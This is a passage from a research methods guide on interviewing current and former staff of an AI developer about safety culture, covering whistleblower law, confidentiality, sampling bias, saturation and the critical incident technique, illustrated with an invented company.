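That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. In July, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. They alleged that the company also required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, 2025). OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

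The Information confirms that OpenAI has removed the exit policy. This lets former staff criticise the company more freely, but it does not release them from confidentiality. LawAI points out that it also does not change the contract law that made such terms possible. Other clauses can have a similar effect. Meta, for example, enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company.

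An agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it, because few employees want to risk being sued. One respondent to an anonymous survey of AI staff believed that using government channels would have breached their confidentiality agreements. The researcher should therefore ask interviewees what they have signed before asking about events, and suggest that anyone in doubt see an independent lawyer. AIWI helps insiders find one, often for free. Researchers may need legal advice as well. AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company, which it has not named, over its campaign for published whistleblowing policies.

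People who speak can also face a lawsuit or even prosecution if they wrongfully disclose a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover an employee who tells a researcher, and a researcher who knowingly accepts the secret may also be liable.

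A study of safety practice rarely needs trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues argue that a company's methods for testing its models might be trade secrets, but a finding of substantial risk might not be. An engineer can say "I told my manager the results worried me, and he said the date was fixed" without describing how the company trained the model. If she starts to explain the training method, the interviewer should stop her.

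### Which recipients whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation when they give certain kinds of information to certain recipients. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or inside the company. It does not cover doubts about a model that involve no violation of law.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, adds protection for staff who report certain problems involving the most advanced AI models. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's safety and transparency rules, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing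 over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in the same protected group who have authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to researchers or journalists.

SB 53's new protection covers few employees, because the California Legislature limited it to those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". At the invented developer, that might mean roughly the 60 people on safety teams, or 5% of staff. The other 1,140 would have to rely mainly on section 1102.5, which still protects them if they report violations of SB 53. Neither law would be likely to protect an engineer outside the safety teams who reported only that an objection had gone unanswered.

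The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a broader bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. No contract could waive these rights. But the only recipients the bill names are regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company.

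Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but criticise this gap. They propose protecting people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They also point out that the bill may not cover employees of outside evaluation organisations, because they do not work for the developer. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices could therefore have less protection than the developer's own staff.

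The bill has not become law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a separate draft that would create whistleblower protections but also override state laws on model development for three years. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections survive.

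The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects workers, former workers and several other groups who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to breaches of that act. People can report inside the company or to a public authority, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reports about AI. They can also disclose a breach publicly, including through the press, if they reported it to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can do the same if the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if they have good reason to expect that an authority would fail to deal with it or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation.

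A confidential research interview does not easily fit this exception, because it does not make the information public. It is less clear whether the exception covers a speaker whose account a researcher later publishes.

| Law | Protected recipients | Does it cover a researcher or journalist? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Government agencies; people inside the company | No |
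| SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; superiors; certain colleagues | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; people with authority inside the company | No |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | People inside the company; public authorities; the public, under conditions | A journalist sometimes; a confidential research interview probably not |

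American labour law protects non-managerial employees who act together over their working conditions, and this can include talking to the press. Long hours before a release might count as a working condition, but concern that the model could harm the public probably would not.

Even disclosing to a protected recipient does not guarantee an employee's safety. A letter in *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (Senator Grassley's office, 2026) relays an allegation that Meta dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with the Senate. The letter invites Meta to dispute this and does not establish how the company would have identified the whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws mostly provide a remedy after retaliation, and the employee may have to spend years in court to get it.

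The example study's consent terms should therefore state that whistleblower law probably does not cover the interview. If an interviewee describes something a statute covers, the researcher should explain that a report to the Attorney General could carry legal protection that the interview lacks. The interviewee can both make the report and give the interview, but should get legal advice on which to do first.

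### How a job description identifies a speaker

Suppose the example study quotes "a research engineer on an evaluation team who joined in 2024". The developer has one evaluation team, with eight members. Five are research engineers and three joined in 2024, but only one member fits both descriptions. Public career profiles list job titles and start dates, so even an outsider could find her name in a few minutes.

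Coarser descriptions fit more people, but they tell the reader less.

| Attribution | People who fit | What the reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| A research engineer on an evaluation team who joined in 2024 | 1 | She probably saw test results herself and was there for all six releases |
| A member of an evaluation team | 8 | The speaker probably saw test results, but may have joined last month |
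| A member of the safety teams | 60 | The speaker works on safety, but may know about the tests only from colleagues |
| An employee | 1,200 | The speaker works at the company |

A reader cannot tell from the last description whether the speaker witnessed the events or is repeating gossip, or whether three critical quotations come from three teams or from three friends who sit together. The researcher can recover some of this information by describing what the speaker was in a position to know rather than what her job was. "An employee who saw the results and was there for all six releases" might fit 40 people, and it keeps the two facts that matter most for judging her account of the change.

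Counting the people who fit a description still overstates how well a speaker is protected. If a manager thinks one member of a team of eight is five times as likely to have complained as each of the others, he will put the chance that it was her at 5/(5 + 7), or 42%, rather than 12.5%. If he knows that only two of the eight gave interviews, he has only those two to choose between, which is another reason to keep the list of interviewees from the company.

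The details of a speaker's account may identify her, however the researcher attributes it. If she repeats a vice-president's joke about a launch party, he will remember whom he said it to. The researcher could write that "a senior manager dismissed the objection", but readers then couldn't judge for themselves whether he had dismissed it. The speaker should decide whether including the joke is worth the risk of being identified.

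Labels such as "Engineer 4" can also help readers identify a speaker, because they link everything that person says across the report. If one quotation mentions a recent move from London and another mentions parental leave, the two together may fit only one person. Omitting labels prevents this, but readers then can't tell how many people the quotations come from. Some researchers change details, such as a speaker's team or sex, to disguise the speaker. Leaving a detail out is usually better, since a false one may lead readers to a wrong conclusion or cast suspicion on a colleague who said nothing.

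### Whether assurances make people more candid

Survey researchers have tested assurances of confidentiality by giving different versions to different people. In 1995 Eleanor Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller pooled the results of many such experiments. They found that promising confidentiality improved responses to sensitive questions only slightly and made no reliable difference to responses to other questions.

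Anonymity may have a larger effect. In 2000, Anthony Ong and David Weiss reported an experiment in which students had a chance to cheat and the researchers secretly recorded who did. When the researchers later asked about it, roughly three in four of the students who had cheated admitted it when their answers were anonymous, compared with one in four when they were confidential. Few studies of disclosure can check answers against the truth. But the experiment involved students in one setting, and admitting to cheating is a different decision from describing a manager's conduct. Still, the result suggests that the example study's anonymous form might bring out things that its interviews miss.

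Longer assurances can backfire. In experiments that Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz published in 1992, people who received a more elaborate promise of confidentiality were less willing to take part and expected more threatening questions. They may have taken the length of the promise as a sign that they had something to fear. Staff at an AI developer already know that talking is risky, and the experiments don't show whether a detailed promise would therefore alarm them less or would confirm what they suspected.

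People are also poor judges of how well a researcher protects them. Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found in 2011 that people admitted to more sensitive behaviour on an unprofessional-looking website than on a professional-looking one, though the unprofessional site gave them less reason to trust it. A friendly, casual interviewer may likewise get more disclosures while protecting people badly, so the number of disclosures is not evidence that the safeguards work.

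For the example study, a reasonable compromise is to put two or three plain sentences about confidentiality in the invitation and go through the full terms before the interview begins. Even the short version has to mention that a court could order the researcher to reveal a name, a limit the Belfast Project's form left out.

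## Choosing whom to hear and allowing for those who stay silent

A researcher can tell whose voices are missing from a study only if the sampling frame covers everyone the study could have invited.

### Building the list with and without the company's help

In the example study, the sampling frame includes the 1,200 current staff and the 100 people who left during the 18 months, since all 1,300 could describe at least part of the period. Contractors may belong in the frame too. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has its safety culture assessors select both contractors and employees from a plant's rosters.

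If the company supplies the list of current and former employees, the researcher should ask for each person's team, level and start date, and for the end dates of those who left. The researcher should also check the list, because it could accidentally or deliberately omit a dissolved team or people on leave. A simple test is to find 50 employees through public career profiles and see whether the list includes them.

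Without the company's help, the researcher has to combine public sources such as career profiles and the author lists of technical papers. Suppose the profiles yield 800 current staff and the papers 300, with 240 people on both lists. The profiles then cover 80% of the authors. If they covered 80% of all staff, the company would have 1,000 employees. But suppose it actually has 1,200. The estimate is too low because researchers who publish are more likely to keep a public profile than people in security or operations. The people on neither list are probably the ones outsiders hear from least.

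The next step is to divide the list into groups that probably differ in what their members know or what they risk by speaking. Team, seniority, length of service and current or former employment all matter, but using them all creates too many groups. Five kinds of team, three levels and two lengths of service already make 30 groups, so 30 interviews would cover only one person per group, whom colleagues could easily identify. The example study uses four groups: the safety teams (60 people), other staff who were there for all six releases (665), other staff who joined later (475), and former staff (100).

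Executives who decide on releases should be sampled separately, because there are only a handful of them and a random draw would probably miss them. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) recommends treating any essential source as a group of one and always including it. The NRC likewise plans to interview every head of a functional group and every manager above them. The example study should interview all the executives who approved the six releases and report their accounts separately, so that they don't overwhelm everyone else's.

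For other staff, the NRC's rule is to interview about 20% of the groups closest to the problem and 10% of the rest. At the invented developer, that would mean 12 people from the safety teams and 114 others. A regulator with a team of assessors can manage this, but a small research group may have time for only 30 interviews with current staff. If it divided these in proportion to each group's size, only one or two would be with people from the safety teams. In the example study, researchers instead interview 12 people from the safety teams, 12 long-serving staff from elsewhere and six newcomers.

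A sample of 12 safety staff, 12 long-serving staff and six newcomers over-represents the safety teams, so the researcher has to weight each group by its real size. If six of the safety staff, three of the long-serving staff and none of the newcomers held back an objection, the raw share is nine in 30, or 30%, and the weighted estimate is 16%.

### Random, purposive and snowball sampling

In random sampling, the researcher draws names by lot, so everyone in a group has the same chance of an invitation. If the people drawn take part and are candid, their answers give a rough estimate for the whole group. For example, if six of 30 people drawn from the whole staff report holding back, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who would report this runs from about 8% to 39%.

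Most interview researchers instead choose people for what they are likely to know, which is called purposive sampling. According to *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, the aim is to include every relevant variant of the subject being studied. In the example study, the researcher might look for the people who lodged the five formal objections, the managers who received them, and engineers who worked on a release that drew none.

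Such interviews can establish that something happens and how. If three engineers on different teams each describe a product manager talking them out of a written objection, the researcher has found a mechanism worth reporting, but still doesn't know how common it is. *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health* says that researchers can generalise from such small samples, often by linking the cases to theory, but not statistically.

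Standard advice on purposive sampling can mislead researchers who are studying silence. *African Primary Care Research* recommends choosing people who are known for their views and "are not afraid to voice them" over people who are quiet or withdrawn. A researcher who follows this advice at an AI developer will leave out the employees who could best explain why people don't object.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes its sample of 17 AI safety experts as "pseudo-randomly selected" for varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority, and ease of tracking them down. These criteria make it a purposive sample and partly a convenience sample. McLean approached staff at MIRI, a historically influential AI safety organisation, but none was available, and many participants criticised the organisation. McLean discloses this and warns that if seven respondents expressed a view, the other ten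 did not necessarily disagree, because some topics never came up in their interviews. The example study can avoid this problem for its main counts by asking everyone the same few questions.

In snowball sampling, each participant names others. *Sampling in epidemiological research* recommends it for populations that are hard to find or reluctant to be identified, such as users of illegal drugs, and warns that it can cause major bias. When an AI developer refuses to cooperate, snowball sampling may be the only way to reach people there. It can show that a problem exists and lead to documents or witnesses that no public source reveals.

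Interviews arranged through referrals provide weaker corroboration than the same number of independent interviews. If ten people in one circle of friends describe the same ignored objection, perhaps only one of them saw it and told the others. Referrals also create a security problem, because whoever suggests a name knows that person may have talked. A researcher can reduce the first problem by starting several chains in different parts of the company, limiting each participant to two referrals, and asking each to suggest someone who would disagree with them. To reduce the second, the researcher can ask participants to pass on the researcher's contact details without reporting back whom they told.

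A study can combine the three designs if the report keeps their results separate. The example study uses random sampling for its counts, purposive sampling for key witnesses, and snowball sampling only for former staff it cannot find otherwise.

### Why volunteers cannot show how common a concern is

Suppose 20% of the developer's 1,200 staff, or 240 people, have a serious concern about safety. A researcher invites everyone to take part. Concerned staff are keener to talk, so 15% of them volunteer, compared with 5% of the rest. The researcher hears from 36 concerned people and 48 others. Of these 84 participants, 43% report a serious concern, more than twice the true share.

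If concerned staff are afraid instead, only 3% of them might volunteer, compared with 10% of the rest. The study would then include about seven concerned people and 96 others. Only 7% of participants would report a concern, even though the company is the same in both cases and every participant tells the truth.

Participants' odds of having a concern equal the odds among all staff multiplied by the participation rate of staff with a concern, divided by the rate of staff without one. With 240 staff who have a concern and 960 who don't, the true odds are 0.25. If the ratio of the rates is 3, the odds among participants are 0.75, which means 43% of them have a concern. If the ratio is 0.3, the odds are 0.075, or 7%. Doubling both participation rates leaves the ratio unchanged, so a campaign that brings in twice as many volunteers can reproduce the same error.

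The researcher also cannot work out from the 43% what share of all staff are concerned. At another company of the same size, 720 staff, or 60%, might have a serious concern. If 5% of them and 10% of the other 480 volunteered, the study would again hear from 36 concerned people and 48 others, even though this company has three times as many concerned employees.

The volunteers' answers do give a range for the share of all staff who have a concern. If none of the 1,116 people who stayed away has one, the true share is 36 in 1,200, or 3%. If all of them do, it is 1,152 in 1,200, or 96%. In general, if a share *r* of the staff takes part and a share *m* of the participants report a concern, the true share lies between *mr* and *mr* + (1 − *r*). The width of the range is the share of staff who did not take part, here 93 percentage points.

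*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies these bounds to election polls. In one American poll in 2024, pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, a rate of about 1.4%. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. With no assumptions about the people who did not respond, the paper's formula gives a total margin of about 49 points. A larger sample would reduce only the sampling error.

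Researchers have long found such bounds too pessimistic to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them for surveys with missing data in 1953, then abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. Pollsters can check earlier polls against election results, but no equivalent record shows how many employees of an AI developer were worried, so the pessimistic bounds are harder to dismiss here.

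Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters who know nothing about the missing voters should report the middle of the range, since this minimises the largest possible error. For the 84 volunteers, the middle would be 49.5%. Quoting that figure for a company instead of the more informative range would be a mistake, because readers would probably remember "half the staff" and forget the margin of 46.5 points on either side.

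Assumptions can narrow the range. If the researcher can defend the assumption that between 10% and 40% of the people who stayed away share the concern, the range becomes 12% to 40%. Weighting by team, another common remedy, corrects only for differences between teams. It gives every engineer on a team the same weight, so the error remains if worried engineers are more likely to volunteer than their contented colleagues on the same team. Quotas, which fix how many people the study hears from each group, have the same limitation when volunteers fill them.

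### How many interviews are enough

A random sample can also miss things by chance. Suppose a share *q* of the staff know some fact. Each randomly chosen interviewee has a chance of 1 − *q* of not knowing it, so the chance that *n* interviewees all fail to know it is about

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

If each interview has a 10% chance of revealing a fact (*q* = 10%), ten interviews will miss it 35% of the time, 20 will miss it 12% of the time, and 30 will miss it 4% of the time. The 35% figure appears in the market research magazine Quirk's, in an example about a clinic trying to find patients annoyed by a moody employee.

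This assumes that everyone who knows the fact will mention it. If only half would, the effective *q* falls to 5%, and 30 interviews miss the fact 21% of the time. Adding random interviews is a poor way to uncover rare knowledge. If four people in a company of 1,200 know that someone removed a failed test from a release file, 30 random interviews will miss all four about 90% of the time. But if those four belong to an evaluation team of eight, interviewing four randomly chosen members of that team will miss all of them only one time in 70, though those who know would still have to be willing to talk about it.

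Many interview researchers instead stop at saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) reviews several studies of past projects, which suggest that this happens early. In one, based on 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, the first six interviews contained 70% of the 114 themes that researchers eventually identified, and the first 12 contained 92%.

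Those percentages overstate how complete small samples are. Their denominator is the number of themes found in all the interviews, so they reach 100% by the last interview no matter how many themes remain undiscovered. Guest and his co-authors instead propose dividing the number of new themes by the number found in the first few interviews. If the first six interviews yield 40 themes and the next three add two, the new information is 5%, which meets the looser of their two thresholds. The stricter one requires no new themes. This method makes a claim of saturation easy to check, but they acknowledge that meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee saturation.

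The number of interviews needed also depends on what the researcher wants to learn. In a study of 25 interviews by Monique Hennink and colleagues, nine were enough to identify the range of common issues. Understanding the less common, more abstract issues took between 16 and 24, and some were never fully understood. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* finds that near saturation may be sufficient, but that loosely structured interviews and less knowledgeable participants may require larger samples. An engineer might say in one sentence that she didn't object, but finding out what she thought would happen if she did may take the whole interview, and her answer may only make sense when compared with several others.

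Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject saturation for the kind of analysis they practise. They regard themes as interpretations that a researcher produces, so there is no fixed stock of themes to exhaust. They also find that researchers often claim saturation without explaining how they established it. They call it, at least in part, a "rhetorical device" for justifying a sample size. Sim, Saunders and colleagues, in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, object similarly to formulas like the one above, which treat each mention of a theme as interchangeable.

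Their objection is persuasive for a theme such as "people feel that release dates are fixed", which depends on how the researcher groups and interprets many remarks. It is less persuasive for the removed test, because whether somebody removed it is a matter of fact, and an employee knew about it before the interviewer arrived. The formula is useful for facts of that kind.

Interviews can stop producing anything new because the researcher has heard everything, or because everyone who would have said something different stayed away. Twelve employees recommended by management may start repeating one another after the fourth interview. Van Rijnsoever points out that the chance of discovering something falls when people have strategic reasons to withhold it, and that a low chance sharply increases the number of interviews needed. In his simulations with about 100 pieces of information, each known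 on average to fewer than one source in ten, random sampling generally needed more than 1,000 sources to find everything. Choosing only sources who would add something new reduced this to about 46.

With the efficient approach, the researcher hears each piece of information from fewer people, which leaves less protection against a speaker who is mistaken or lying. In the example study, if one person claims that a manager suppressed a test, it is worth looking for a second witness even when the researcher already understands the story.

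### People who have left

Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, and they can describe an objection from start to finish, including the consequences for the person who raised it. But their reasons for leaving may be related to the safety culture the study measures.

Suppose that at the start of the 18 months, 200 of the 800 staff thought the company handled objections badly. Of those 200, 60 were among the 100 people who then left, and 140 were among the 700 who stayed. Interviewing only the leavers would give a figure of 60%, and interviewing only those who stayed would give 20%. Pooling equal numbers of each would give 40%. To get the true figure of 25%, the researcher has to give the leavers' answers one-eighth of the total weight, however many of them agree to talk.

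A former employee's reason for leaving can bias their account. Someone who resigned over a release may remember earlier meetings as steps towards that decision, and someone the company dismissed may want revenge. But a person may also have resigned because she saw test results that most of her colleagues never saw, and discounting her account because she left in protest would remove some of the best evidence. The researcher should ask all former employees why they left and compare what people with different reasons say about the same event. If an engineer who resigned in anger and another who left for a better salary both remember a manager refusing to read a test report, the first engineer's anger is much less of a reason to doubt the account.

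Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. An employee who left in the fifth month may have seen only the first or second of the six releases, and news from friends who still work there is hearsay. The company may since have replaced the manager or changed the procedure. So the researcher records the last release each leaver witnessed and uses their account only for events up to that date. Accounts can also go out of date between interview and publication. McLean's interviews took place over 11 months, and in one early case a year passed before the write-up.

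Some former employees have new jobs or causes that could influence their accounts. Someone now at a rival developer may gain from making the old company look careless, while someone who hopes to sell it services may gain from making it look careful. Those who have joined an advocacy group, become a witness in a lawsuit or signed an open letter have taken a public position that would be embarrassing to revise. Readers should be told about these interests, in terms general enough not to identify the speaker, although none of them shows that an account is false.

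Former employees with public profiles and large followings are the easiest to find. Those who moved quietly to another industry are harder to trace, but they may have the least to gain from telling any particular story. If the company provides the full list of 100 former employees, the researcher can draw names from it and put more effort into reaching those who are hard to trace.

### People who have stayed

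Current staff know what is happening now, and sometimes what came of earlier concerns. Someone who has left may sincerely report that management ignored her objection, unaware that her former team fixed the problem three months later. Researchers will miss such corrections if they treat critical accounts as brave and favourable ones as public relations.

Current employees are also a self-selected group. Some stay because they think the company handles risk well. Others stay because they hope to improve it from inside, are waiting for shares to vest, or have stopped worrying about things that once troubled them. New recruits chose to join the company knowing its reputation. These choices can make opinion within the company appear to improve even when no one has changed their mind.

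At the developer described above, 200 employees, or 25% of staff, initially thought that the company handled objections badly. After 60 of these critics and 40 other people left, the company hired 500 people, 50 of whom share the critical view. The critics now number 190 out of 1,200, or 16%. Among the 700 people who were there throughout, the share was 20% at the beginning and has not changed, but management could present the overall fall from 25% to 16% as progress. A researcher who wants to measure change should therefore compare the same people over time where possible, and report newcomers separately.

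Loyalists deserve the same treatment as critics. An employee's affection for the company doesn't make her account false, and her favourable account is strong evidence if she can describe a release the company delayed at her request. General praise from someone who has never had a doubt is weaker evidence, as is general criticism from someone who has never tried to raise a concern. The researcher can ask both groups about the last time the company gave something up for safety, who made the decision, and what happened next.

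Some long-serving staff also no longer notice problems. A person who has worked through 20 rushed releases may stop describing them as rushed. Newcomers notice these problems more easily because they can compare the company with their last employer, so the example study reserves six interviews for them.

### Inviting by lot and following up refusals

The researcher puts the names in each group in random order and invites people from the top of the list. If someone refuses, the researcher moves on to the next name but still counts the refusal. Replacing that person with a volunteer would bring back the bias that the random order was meant to prevent.

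Substitutes that the company offers pose a similar problem. The NRC lets its assessors agree on substitutes when someone is unavailable because of shift work, holidays, illness or "press of duty", but they must check who attends a group interview and question any substitution. At an AI developer, staff are busiest just before a release, and the busiest people often know most about it. The example study should wait three weeks for them rather than accept a colleague who is available sooner.

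The invitation can let people answer two questions by phone or on a form instead of giving an interview, with no further contact afterwards. The questions could be "Did you have a doubt about any of the six releases that you did not raise?" and "What would have made you willing to give an interview?" Making this offer in the first invitation avoids pressing someone who has already refused. The answers to the second question also matter, because losing people who were short of time distorts a study differently from losing people who were afraid of their manager.

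The final report should include a table of who was asked and what they did. For the example study, it might look like this:

| Group | People in group | Invited | Full interview | Short answers only | Declined or did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | 60 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Other staff, there for all six releases | 665 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Other staff, joined later | 475 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
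| Former staff | 100 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The second row shows how much the follow-up helps. Three of the 12 long-serving staff who gave full interviews had held back an objection. If the other eight give no answers, the share of the 20 invited people who held back could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. If four of the eight answer the short questions and two of them had also held back, the range narrows to between 25% and 45%. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty because the 20 people represent 665, but the researcher no longer has to guess about nine-tenths of the company.

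A separate row for a team as small as the evaluation team could expose the people who spoke. The researcher should therefore merge small groups before publishing, even though readers then can't see which team was reluctant to talk.

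## Interviewing people about what has changed

Each participant in the example study gives the researcher about an hour. Scripting more of that hour makes the answers easier to compare but gives participants less chance to bring up something the researcher had not thought of.

### Structured, semi-structured and open interviews

In a structured interview, the researcher asks everyone the same questions in the same words and order. If 30 people are asked "Did you have a doubt about any of the six releases that you did not raise?" and six say yes, the researcher can report that six out of 30 had a doubt they did not raise. But if engineers have stopped objecting at release meetings because they now settle their worries in a private chat group, a structured interview about the meetings will show that they stopped objecting without revealing the chat group.

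In an open interview, the researcher raises a topic and the speaker decides where to take it. Someone may well mention the chat group within ten minutes. But if five of the 30 people interviewed mention it, the researcher can't tell whether the other 25 never use it or just talked about something else.

A semi-structured interview combines fixed core questions with unscripted follow-ups. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used this format with 22 people who test AI models by trying to make them misbehave. Researchers have trouble getting permission to watch this work, and watching often wouldn't reveal why people make their choices.

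People can interpret even a fixed question differently. McLean gave 17 experts a set definition of human-level AI and asked what the first such system would look like, but participants often rejected the definition and answered a question they preferred. McLean also revised the questions gradually in response to feedback, so early and late participants answered slightly different lists.

Trying the questions out first prevents some of this. Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) held two mock interviews before settling on their questions for *When Technology Isn't Enough*, which assessed the cybersecurity culture of DNV, a Norwegian risk management company. The mock interviews took place within the project team, whose members already knew what the questions were supposed to mean. The example study would benefit more from trying its questions on two or three former employees of another AI developer,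 who could say what they took "objection" to mean.

The example study fixes the wording of the few questions whose answers it will count. For the rest, it follows the advice in *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research* (Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues, 2009) that interviewers should cover the same subjects in the same detail with everyone, but not necessarily in the same words or order.

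### The critical incident technique

During the Second World War, the psychologist John Flanagan studied why some American military pilots succeeded in training and others failed. According to *Using the Critical Incident Technique to explore situational emotional labor*, he asked trainees and supervisors to report significant events and used their reports to identify what effective people did differently. Flanagan's *The critical incident technique* (1954) set out the method for general use.

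An incident is critical if someone's actions significantly affected the result. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services* points out that it need not be an emergency. For example, it is a critical incident when a manager rereads a test report and postpones a release by two days.

The interviewer begins by asking for one real event. In *Difficulties and Problem-Solving Strategies in Wayfinding Among Adults With Cognitive Disabilities*, a study of how people find their way around a city, the interviewer asked participants to think of a specific moment in the last few months that they had found complex, and added that it could have turned out pleasant or unpleasant. Without that addition, some people would probably assume the researcher wanted a bad experience.

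The interviewer can then ask four follow-up questions to turn a general complaint or compliment into an account that others can check. Suppose an engineer begins, "We raised concerns about the third release, and management ignored them."

The interviewer first asks who did what, and learns that "we" was one colleague, who told a product manager that the model had given dangerous chemistry advice in a test. Next, the interviewer asks what people knew at the time, and learns that the team had run the test twice and got different results. The interviewer then asks what happened afterward. The release went ahead on schedule, and a week later the company added a filter for chemistry questions. Finally, the interviewer asks how the interviewee knows all this. She was in the meeting where her colleague objected, but she read about the filter in a message and heard from a friend that management had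 ignored the objection.

The researcher now has a witness to the objection and has learned of a filter that may or may not have been a response to it. That possibility makes the claim that management ignored the objection much weaker.

Interviewers need to pay particular attention to "we", because it lets speakers describe what a team did without saying what they did themselves. *Healthcare managers’ experiences of technostress and the actions they take* describes a similar problem in Sweden, where people often say "one" when they mean "I". The interviewers asked follow-up questions about the speaker's own experience.

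*Application of the critical incident technique*, a study of hospital workers in Ireland, concluded that the technique prompted clearer memories of what led to an event and what resulted from it. The participants had recently taken part in improvement work, which may have made such events easier to recall. Clearer memories are also not necessarily more accurate.

Butterfield and colleagues count an incident only if the speaker gives an example of it or explains why it mattered. "My colleagues were supportive" does not count until the speaker describes a time when their support helped. In the example study, the same rule should apply to both "management always listens" and "management never listens." Butterfield and colleagues also ask what would have helped but was missing, which is a good question for someone who kept quiet.

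Two of their other rules suit counselling research better than safety research. They normally keep a category of incidents only if at least a quarter of participants contributed to it, which would exclude reports of a removed test that only four people knew about. They also give participants the final say on whether to include an incident from their interview, so someone having second thoughts could remove a true account.

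The critical incident technique tends to collect unusual events. Flanagan intended this because he thought people could identify extreme behaviour more accurately than average behaviour (quoted in the University of Warwick's *Critical Incidents*, 2013). But a researcher who hears only about dramatic confrontations will learn little about an ordinary week. *The critical incident technique reappraised* (Bott and Tourish, 2016) distinguishes incidents that are typical of an organisation from those that are not. To help tell them apart, the interviewer can ask how often something similar happens and when it last did.

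People find it harder to remember keeping quiet than speaking up, because nothing visible happened. Interviewers can help by asking about moments when the person could have spoken. An engineer who says she "never really objected" may still remember the evening she wrote a message to her manager and deleted it.

### Timelines and the order of events

People often remember that something happened better than they remember when. Misdating an event is called telescoping, and it commonly makes events seem more recent than they were. In a study of change, this can create a false trend. Suppose staff raised 12 doubts in 18 months, six in each half. If they remember two of the first six as happening in the second half, the researcher will count four doubts followed by eight and report that the number doubled.

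Dated landmarks reduce people's tendency to report older events as recent. In 1983 Elizabeth Loftus and Wesley Marburger reported experiments in which they asked people whether they had been victims of crime. People reported fewer crimes when asked about the time since the eruption of Mount St Helens than when asked about the past six months, although the periods were roughly the same. The eruption apparently stopped them from including older crimes.

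Model releases are convenient landmarks for dating events at an AI developer. In the example study, the interviewer provides a sheet with the dates of the six releases and the names staff used for them. The interviewee adds personal dates, such as joining the company, changing teams or returning from leave. For each incident, the interviewer asks which two releases it fell between. If an engineer says that her colleague objected just after she changed teams, and she changed teams before the third release, the objection cannot have concerned the fifth.

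A timeline also helps counter hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an outcome that one had expected it. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported that students who had predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After a release goes wrong, engineers may similarly remember a vague unease as a clear warning, and do so sincerely.

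The interviewer asks about events in the order they happened. The first question is "What had you seen by the day before the release?" and the second is "What did you do about it?" Only then does the interviewer ask what went wrong. People can easily revise their memory of how they felt, so having rerun a test or messaged a colleague is better evidence that someone had doubts than remembering being worried.

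Release dates are poor landmarks if the company releases small updates every few weeks and nobody can tell them apart. They can also draw attention away from the months in between, when people may have settled their doubts informally. The sheet should contain only neutral facts. If it labels the fourth release "the failed launch", the speaker will know what the researcher thinks before answering.

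### Vignettes about an invented colleague

Some staff have never seen anyone object to a release, and others won't discuss the time they did. A vignette, a short invented story that the speaker comments on, gives both groups something to talk about. For example:

"Two days before a release, an engineer who joined six months ago notices that her team ran an important safety test on an older version of the model. What does she do? Who does she tell, and what happens next?"

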